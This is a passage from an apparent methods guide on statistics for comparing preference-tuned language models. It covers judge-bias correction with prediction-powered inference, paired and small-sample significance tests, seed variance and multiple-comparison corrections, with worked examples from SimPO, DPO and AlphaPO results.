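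The judge alone scores $n$ prompts, and people prefer A on $m_A$ of the labelled prompts and B on $m_B$. With $n = 500$ and $m_A = m_B = 100$, the standard error is 6.7 points. The 95% interval runs from 34% to 60%, so the correction removes the evidence that A is better without showing that B is. Treating the two rates as exact would give a standard error of 4.0 points and an interval from 39% to 55%, which is far too narrow.

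Human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate here. If people split 100 to 100 on the 200 labelled prompts, A's win rate is 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points, about half that of the corrected score. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. For two evenly matched methods and unlimited prompts for the judge, the two agreement rates must exceed about 85% if they are equal. If one is higher, the other can be somewhat lower, as with 95% and 80%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

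They also calculate how to divide a labelling budget. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio is roughly

$$\frac{m_B}{m_A} \approx \frac{1-p}{p}\sqrt{\frac{1-q_B}{1-q_A}}.$$

More labels should go to the kind of prompt where the judge makes more errors, and to the kind that is more common. In the example, the ratio is 1.1, or about 105 labels to 95, so an equal split works almost as well. An uneven split matters more when one method wins most prompts or one error rate is much higher than the other.

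It is also hard to follow for preferences, because nobody knows which answer people prefer until they label the pair. Using the judge's verdict to find likely B prompts would bias the two rates, so random sampling is safer. If the experimenter labels more of the prompts where the judge picked B, the sample will contain too many cases where the judge and people agree on B, and $q_B$ will come out too high.

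### Why the rates may not carry over

A judge's two rates depend on the answers as well as the judge, so measuring them once and reusing them for every comparison is unreliable, though it would be less work. For example, a judge that favors lists will make different errors when only A writes lists than when both methods do.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, estimated the rates separately for three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena. These are the figures for GPT-4o-mini as judge, in percent:

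| Claude Opus 4 against | Agreement when people prefer Claude | Agreement when people prefer the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 70 | 44 |

Each rate comes from only about 20 to 30 labels and could easily be 10 points off, but the drop from 74% to 44% is still large enough to be a concern. If the rates in the table are exact, this judge would report a 62% win rate for Claude against Qwen3, compared with 45% among voters. Correcting the 62% with the rates from the Gemini 2.5 Flash comparison would give 84%, which is much further from the voters' 45% than the uncorrected figure.

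When a new model is scored before people have judged it, the calibration has to come from other models. This applies to AutoEval, which Arena introduced in July 2026 to give models calibrated automatic ratings until enough human votes arrive.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average and subtracts its average error, without estimating the two agreement rates separately:

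1. Have the judge score all the prompts.
2. Have people label a random sample of them.
3. On each labelled prompt, subtract the judge's score for A (1, ½ or 0) from the human one.
4. Add the average of these differences to the judge's average on the unlabelled prompts.

In the example, people prefer A on 100 of the 200 labelled prompts, or 50%. The judge picks A on 85 of those and on 30 of the other 100, for a total of 115, or 57.5%. The judge's score for A is therefore 7.5 points too high on the labelled prompts. Subtracting this from the uncorrected score of 56% gives a corrected score of 48.5%.

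This version gives the judge full weight, which is too much if its verdicts are noisy. A tuned version, often called PPI++, starts from the human win rate on the labelled prompts and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{H}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{J}_{\text{labelled}})$$

$\bar{H}$ and $\bar{J}$ are the average human and judge scores. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the human and judge verdicts correlate. Here it is about 0.40, which gives 50 + 0.40 × (56 − 57.5) = 49.4%.

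The five ways of estimating A's win rate compare as follows, in percent:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 500 prompts | 56.0 | 2.2 | 51.6 to 60.4 |
| Agreement-rate correction | 47.3 | 6.7 | 34.1 to 60.4 |
| Human labels alone, 200 prompts | 50.0 | 3.5 | 43.1 to 56.9 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 48.5 | 4.0 | 40.7 to 56.3 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 49.4 | 3.1 | 43.3 to 55.5 |

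Only the uncorrected judge gives a significant difference. The tuned method has the smallest error of the four that use human labels, but it is only modestly better than using human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues compared these estimators on real votes in January 2026. For each of three model pairs, they treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled (41 to 49 labels) and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits and counted how often each 90% interval contained the win rate calculated from all the votes.

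| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | From 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Agreement-rate correction | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | About 90% | 27 to 30 |

An interval 76 points wide is useless, and the tuned method is clearly the best of the four. But the comparison does not include an interval from human labels alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing in this test. The judges were weak on these pairs, and the calibration sets were small.

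Lee and colleagues defend the agreement-rate correction on other grounds. It stays unbiased if A's true win rate differs between the calibration set and the test, as long as the judge's two agreement rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can become biased in that case, because the judge's average error depends on A's true win rate. In the example, the judge overstates A's win rate by 7.5 points when the methods are tied, but by 18.8 points when A's true win rate is 25%. This is a good reason not to reuse an average error from an old calibration set. The problem matters little when the labelled prompts are a random sample from the comparison itself, and the tuned method is then the better choice.

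### Why high agreement can produce more false positives

Arawjo's September 2026 paper presents evalstats, a software library that applies prediction-powered inference to nine standard significance tests. Arawjo also simulated what happens without a correction. In the simulations, a judge with various biases and amounts of noise compared two equally good methods, and Arawjo counted how often an ordinary test declared a winner.

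When the judge graded answers from 1 to 5, false positives were most common at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". They returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. (The agreement scores were variants of kappa and correlation suited to grades.)

Noise and bias in a judge both lower agreement, and noise can also keep a significance test from detecting the bias. Suppose two equally good methods, A and B, each produce 200 answers, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds 0.3 to every grade for A. If the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 2, its grades correlate with true quality at 0.45, and A comes out significantly better about 27% of the time. If the random error is only 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.89 and the false-positive rate to 76%. The bias is the same in both cases, but the test detects it more often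 when the judge is more precise, and the result looks like a difference in quality. A correlation above 0.99 leaves almost no room for a bias.

In Arawjo's simulations of plain win-or-loss verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk of false positives, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them about 37% of the time in one case.

Arawjo's main demonstration uses 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics, which trained raters had already scored. In the invented scenario, a researcher wants to know whether writing quality differs by topic but can't afford to have people grade every essay. Six models from six providers grade the essays, and the researcher averages their grades. As a check, two people grade 30 random essays per topic.

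| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between judges and people | Weighted kappa 0.66 |
| Test on the judges' grades | p = 0.00019 |
| Test on the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays | p = 0.47 |
| Corrected test with 30 labels per topic | p = 0.31 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the topics were really equal. The researcher would have reported a highly significant result that the full human scores don't support. The six judges had mainly overrated essays on one topic, by 0.15 points, and slightly underrated those on another. Averaging their grades didn't remove this shared bias. When Arawjo repeated the exercise with 300 different random choices of labelled essays, the corrected procedure reported a false finding in 3.7% of the repetitions.

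A bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example from the same paper, a new prompt made answers better but shorter, and the judge gave longer answers higher scores, so its scores showed no difference between the prompts. After a correction based on 15 labelled items per prompt, the new prompt led by 1.43 points on a 25-point scale, close to the true 1.5. Over 60 random draws, the corrected lead averaged 1.46 points, and the correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of the draws.

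The value of a judge after correction depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its scores and people's. With $m$ labelled prompts out of $N$, the corrected result is about as precise as one from

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2(1-m/N)}$$

human labels. Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge below 0.2. The judge in the worked example has a $\rho^2$ of 0.31, so 200 labels and 500 further verdicts are worth about 257 labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from that judge, reducing the standard error of a close win rate to 1.5 points would take roughly 770 human labels.

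## Testing whether one method beats another

Two tuned models almost never get exactly the same score, so researchers need a rule for deciding when a gap is evidence that one method is better. A sound test has five steps:

1. Write down the claim, the main score and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Choose enough prompts and training seeds to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.
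3. Analyze the difference between the methods on each prompt, not just their two averages.
4. Correct for the number of comparisons that could have produced a win.
5. Report the difference with an interval, whether or not it is significant.

### The smallest difference that matters

"SimPO beats DPO" could mean that one SimPO model scores higher than one DPO model, or that training with SimPO usually gives a better model. The first is enough for a developer choosing which of two finished models to release, but a paper about tuning methods needs evidence that the advantage would reappear in new training runs.

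The smallest difference that matters depends on the resources each method needs. SimPO doesn't keep a reference model in memory, so a developer might adopt it even if it only ties with DPO. The developer then needs to test whether SimPO is at most, say, 2 points worse. The data support this if the whole 95% interval for SimPO's lead lies above −2. An interval from −1 to 3 passes and one from −4 to 5 fails, although neither shows a significant difference. A non-significant result is therefore not enough to show that two methods are equally good.

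### Comparing answers to the same problems

Suppose models A and B both answer the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, with these invented results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 950 | 100 | 1,050 |
| A wrong | 74 | 195 | 269 |
| Total | 1,024 | 295 | 1,319 |

A scores 79.6% and B scores 77.6%, a gap of 2.0 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the gap has a standard error of 1.6 points. The ratio of the gap to its standard error, called $z$, is 1.2, below the 1.96 needed for significance.

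But the models answered the same problems, and on 1,145 of them they were both right or both wrong. Those problems can't favor either model. A paired comparison takes the difference on each problem, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. With $a$ problems that only A solved and $b$ that only B solved, out of $n$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{\sqrt{a+b-(a-b)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{174-26^2/1319}}{1319} = 1.0 \text{ point.}$$

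When we pair the answers, $z$ is 2.0 and the 95% interval runs from just above 0 to 3.9 points, so the difference is significant, which it was not in the unpaired test of the same answers.

This result is still fragile because its significance at the 0.05 level depends on the version of McNemar's test. The test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the 174 problems that only one model solved at least as unevenly as 100 to 74. The exact version gives a p-value of 0.058, while the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.049. A researcher who chooses between them after seeing both can therefore choose the conclusion. If the smallest difference that matters is 2 points, the interval also leaves open whether A's advantage is large enough to matter.

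A's interval runs from 77.4% to 81.8% and B's from 75.4% to 79.9%. They overlap, but the paired difference is significant, so Hariri and colleagues' recommendation to declare no winner when intervals overlap is too strict here. With equal standard errors and independent scores, two 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the scores is at least 2.8 times its standard error.

### How much pairing helps

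When a paper gives each model's standard error but not the individual results, a reader can still calculate the paired error for an assumed correlation $\rho$ between the two models' scores on the same prompts. Miller gives the formula:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

In the GSM8K example, $\rho$ is 0.61. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of one model's score. This implies a correlation near 0.5, which is a reasonable guess when there is no better estimate. Two tunings of one checkpoint may correlate more strongly.

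Wang also separated the noise from the choice of test questions from the noise from sampling a model's answers. In paired comparisons, the sampling noise was usually larger, because much of the difference in question difficulty cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a gap must be about 11 points to be significant with an unpaired test and about 8 with a paired one. With pairing and many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

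Researchers have to average each model's scores on repeated answers to the same problem before comparing models because, as Miller points out, ten answers to each of 30 problems aren't 300 independent observations.

Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor substitute for averaging several answers per question. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Averaging many answers to each question lowers the variance of the question scores from 1/4 towards 1/12. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question scores 0 or 1, and the variance is 1/4 however many times the questions are repeated.

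### Choosing the number of prompts

For a power of 80% at the 5% significance level, a paired test of a true difference $\delta$ needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single prompt and 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$. A pilot or an earlier experiment can supply $V$. In the GSM8K example it is 0.13, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,600 problems, compared with 6,600 if the researcher ignores the pairing. GSM8K has half as many as the paired test needs, and a true 2-point lead would reach significance only about half the time.

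For a direct chat comparison without ties, $V$ is close to 0.25. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 prompts, and detecting 53% takes about 2,200.

Sampling more answers per prompt also helps, because it lowers $V$. Miller gives an example with 198 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' underlying success rates. With the variance corrected to 1/12, as before, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 12.9 points to 6.8.

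### SimPO against DPO in a published table

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, introduced a variant of SimPO that changes the shape of its reward function through an extra setting, $\alpha$. They compared it with SimPO and DPO on several models. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the reward model PairRM labeling the training pairs:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Standard error of raw rate | Mean length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | 95% interval |
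|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.18 | 36.84 | 1.40 | 1,885 | 34.1 | 31.5 to 35.9 |
| SimPO | 42.05 | 36.90 | 1.42 | 1,759 | 32.8 | 30.5 to 34.9 |
| AlphaPO | 45.37 | 40.97 | 1.45 | 1,820 | 34.6 | 32.9 to 37.1 |

SimPO leads DPO by 2.87 points on the length-controlled win rate, ties on the raw win rate and trails by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard. The length-controlled lead comes entirely from the length correction, which helps SimPO's score relative to DPO's because SimPO's answers are shorter.

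The paper gives no standard errors for the length-controlled rates, so we have to use the raw ones as an approximation. (Gupta and colleagues label them standard deviations over instructions. They must be standard errors, because a spread of about 40 points between prompts, divided by $\sqrt{805}$, gives 1.4.) The result depends on the unknown correlation:

| Assumed correlation | Standard error of SimPO's lead | $z$ | 95% interval for the lead |
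|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 1.4 | −1.0 to 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 0.1 to 5.6 |

The lead becomes significant once the correlation passes 0.46. Wang's rule of thumb gives an estimate almost exactly at that threshold, so the published table can't show whether the lead is significant, but the per-prompt results would. Gupta and colleagues report that AlphaPO alone beat the baseline more often than SimPO alone did. The same counts for SimPO and DPO would allow a paired test of their raw win rates.

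The raw and Arena-Hard scores don't show that the methods are equal either. Even if the methods' raw scores correlate at 0.5, the interval for their difference runs from −2.7 to 2.8 points. On Arena-Hard, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 1.1 for each score, so DPO's lead is about 0.8 standard errors of the difference if the scores are independent and 1.2 if they correlate at 0.5. A researcher who chose Arena-Hard as the main score would have reported a small, non-significant win for DPO.

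These errors reflect only the choice of prompts and some of the randomness in the answers and verdicts. They don't include randomness in training or the judge's bias, which needs human labels to correct. According to the appendix, the scores come from the best runs, so repeating the runs with new seeds would probably give somewhat lower scores.

A small standard error doesn't mean that a method is stable. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its own method with SimPO and cites standard errors of 1.50 and 1.54 as a sign of more stable performance. When each verdict is simply a win or a loss, the standard error depends only on the win rate and the number of prompts, so a model that lost every comparison would have a standard error of zero.

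### Small tests

If a model solves 30% of the 30 problems on AIME, its score has a standard error of 8.4 points. If two models' scores were independent, one would need to solve seven more problems than the other, a lead of 23 points, for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and sampling several answers to each problem help, but the usual formulas are less accurate with so few problems.

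The 1.96 in a 95% interval comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. Even at 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves none of 30 problems, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, gives 0% to 11.4%.

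Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely. After $S$ right answers out of $N$, it describes the true accuracy with the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+N-S)$. The main simulations favored this method because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution it assumes. The researchers also tried other distributions, and the method's coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual intervals.

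Small paired tests can give false confidence too. Suppose A solves four AIME problems that B misses, and B solves none that A misses. The paired formula gives A a lead of 13.3 points with an interval from 1.2 to 25.5, which looks significant. But McNemar's mid-p value is 0.063. The Bonett-Price method adds one to the number of problems only A solved, one to the number only B solved, and two to the total, then applies the same formula. Its interval runs from −1.9 to 26.9.

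Arawjo recommends both of these methods for tests of 15 to 100 items with right-or-wrong scores, and the Wilson interval for a single model. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired data and ran much faster. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the test's questions. On paired right-or-wrong data, no version of it reached the intended coverage, even with 100 items.

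The choice of formula matters little for GSM8K. In the earlier example, the Bonett-Price interval differs from the ordinary paired one by about a hundredth of a point. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, there is little reason not to use the better formulas, since they take no real extra work.

### Prompts that belong together

All the formulas so far assume that prompts are independent. They often aren't, for example when a test includes several turns of one conversation, translations of one question or many questions about one document. If method A handles a document badly, it may lose on every question about that document.

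Miller measured the effect with real models. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the ten versions of each problem gave 1.62. The full set therefore provided about as much information as 700 independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

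When all groups have the same size $m$ and any two items in a group have correlation $r$, the variance is $1+(m-1)r$ times what it would be if the items were independent. MT-Bench has 80 conversations of two turns each. If A's advantage on the two turns correlates at 0.5, the variance is 1.5 times as large, and the 160 verdicts give about as much precision as 107 independent ones.

For a comparison of two methods, the correlation that matters is between the differences, not between the scores. If $d_{ic}$ is A's score minus B's on prompt $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar d$ is the average difference over all $n$ prompts, the standard error is

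$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within a group. The total is large if they all have the same sign, but unrelated deviations partly cancel. When groups are equal in size, a simpler way to get the same answer is to average the differences within each group and treat those averages as the data. The sample size is then the number of groups, so 1,000 questions about ten documents give only ten data points. Bowyer and colleagues found that this kind of correction still gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups.

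### Why more prompts can't replace more seeds

Testing two trained models on more prompts measures those models more precisely, but it doesn't show how the results would differ with another training seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* treats repeated seeds as a control condition, because two runs of the same recipe show how much results can differ when only the seed changes.

*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) shows how variation between seeds can change a conclusion. On a score that measures overlap with reference texts, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.62 to 0.97 points. A single run's 95% interval was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.5 or less. Several differences between models on this score were significant in a paired test on the individual items, but none remained significant once the intervals allowed for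 variation between seeds.

If each method has $S$ training runs and all the models answer the same $N$ prompts, the squared standard error of the difference between the methods is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N}.$$

$\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation across runs of one method, assumed equal for both methods. $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across prompts of the difference between the two methods. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term.

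*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) provides a realistic value for the seed part. It reports a standard deviation of 1.40 points in raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate between three SimPO runs on Mistral-7B. For the prompt part, the AlphaPO table with a correlation of 0.5 implies 40 points. (Both figures include some chance from sampled answers, so the totals below are slightly too high.)

| Seeds per method | Prompts | Seed part | Prompt part | Standard error (points) | Difference detectable with 80% power |
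|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 805 | 3.92 | 1.99 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 8,050 | 3.92 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 805 | 0.78 | 1.99 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 8,050 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Running five seeds per method reduces the standard error more than using ten times as many prompts. With one seed per method, even unlimited prompts would leave a standard error of 2.0. Adding seeds alone isn't enough either. Detecting a 3-point difference requires a standard error below 1.07, and 805 prompts contribute 1.41 however many seeds are run. Ten seeds per method and about 2,100 prompts would be enough. With few seeds, the true requirements are somewhat higher because the experimenter also has to estimate the spread between runs.

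At these values, SimPO's length-controlled lead of 2.87 points in the AlphaPO table would be only 1.2 standard errors in a comparison of the methods. This figure is rough because the seed estimate comes from a different base model and from only three runs. A standard deviation of 1.40 across three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.7 to 8.8.

Two runs can give an even more misleading estimate of seed variation. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall, which would suggest no variation. But the two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions.

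*Learning Where It Matters* made good use of seeds by retraining both SimPO and its own method, GAPO, with three further seeds after choosing the settings. GAPO's raw win rate averaged 38.19% and SimPO's 33.83%. Every GAPO run beat every SimPO run on the length-controlled win rate, but with three runs each, this would happen one time in 20 if the methods were equal. The average raw win rates are stronger evidence, because the 95% interval for GAPO's 4.4-point lead runs from about 1.3 to 7.5 points. That interval applies to these 805 prompts, and a claim about new prompts needs a wider one.

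An experimenter can resample the seeds as well as the prompts to get an interval that covers both sources of chance. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) did this with three training runs, and the intervals were wider than those from resampling prompts alone. An interval based on only three runs is still rough, but training more is often feasible. Gupta and colleagues' Llama runs took about 2.3 hours each on eight A100 chips, so five seeds each for SimPO and DPO would take about a day.

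### False winners

At the 5% level, a method that is no better than DPO has a 2.5% chance of a significant win on one test. Suppose a team tries five such methods on four benchmarks. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false win is 40%. Testing three checkpoints of each model brings the total to 60 tests and the chance to 78%. Real tests overlap, which lowers these figures, but a team that reports only its best result can still easily report a false win.

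Holm's correction keeps the overall risk of a false finding at 5%. It sorts the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Here it is for the three length-controlled comparisons in the AlphaPO table:

| Comparison | Lead (points) | Holm threshold | p-value if independent | p-value at correlation 0.5 |
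|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO over DPO | 6.19 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| AlphaPO over SimPO | 3.32 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| SimPO over DPO | 2.87 | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.042 |

Under Holm's method, only AlphaPO's lead over DPO is significant if the scores are independent, but all three leads are significant if the correlation is 0.5. Under the Bonferroni correction, which uses the threshold of 0.017 for every comparison, only the lead over DPO would be significant in both cases. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and never detects fewer differences, so it is the better default.

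Arawjo recommends two refinements for comparing several methods. Shaffer's procedure relaxes the significance thresholds when earlier results limit how many of the remaining comparisons can be ties. Once a test finds that AlphaPO and DPO differ, SimPO can't equal both, so at most one of the remaining two comparisons can be a true tie and each can use the full 0.05 threshold. The Romano-Wolf procedure accounts for the correlation between the tests, and Arawjo suggests it only for 30 or more prompts.

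The number of comparisons should include every comparison that could have supported the claim. Gupta and colleagues compared three methods on four combinations of model and training data, with three scores each, which makes 36 comparisons. The smallest p-value would then have to be below 0.0014 to be significant. Naming one main score in advance would cut the number of comparisons to 12.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove the bias from choosing a setting by its score on the test prompts. The $\alpha$ values in Gupta and colleagues' best runs are also the ones with the highest length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, so AlphaPO's scores on that benchmark are probably a little too high. Measuring the size of this bias would require new prompts.

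A difference that is no longer significant after correction may still be real. In Li's study, this applies to the leads of ORPO and DPOP over DPO, which had p-values of 0.013 and 0.019. But both comparisons used the same five DPO runs, so an unlucky set of DPO runs would have made both variants look good. The best next step would be to train only ORPO and DPO with new seeds and test the difference at the full 5% level, since a single planned comparison needs no correction.

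### What to disclose

Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Published statistics can also be wrong. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) lists AlpacaEval 2 results for eight methods on two models. Fourteen of the 16 standard errors match the raw win rates. But one method has a raw win rate of 30.43% and a standard error of 1.76, and at that win rate the error over 805 prompts can't exceed 1.62. The paper's own method has a raw win rate of 36.65% and a standard error of 0.92, but win-or-loss verdicts would give 1.70. Without the individual verdicts, a reader can't tell whether the win rates or the errors are wrong.

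A reader can check a comparison if the paper gives:

- the claim, the main score and the smallest difference that matters, with a note of whether the researchers fixed them before testing;
- every method, setting, checkpoint and benchmark they tried, including the failures;
- the numbers of prompts, groups of related prompts, training seeds and answers per prompt;
- the score of every training run, not just the average;
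- how many problems both models solved, only A solved, only B solved and neither solved, or the wins, losses and ties in a chat comparison;
- the difference with its standard error and 95% interval, and whether these include the variation between seeds;
- the significance test, the number of comparisons and the correction;
- any correction for the judge's errors and the human labels behind it;
- the saved answers and the score for each prompt.
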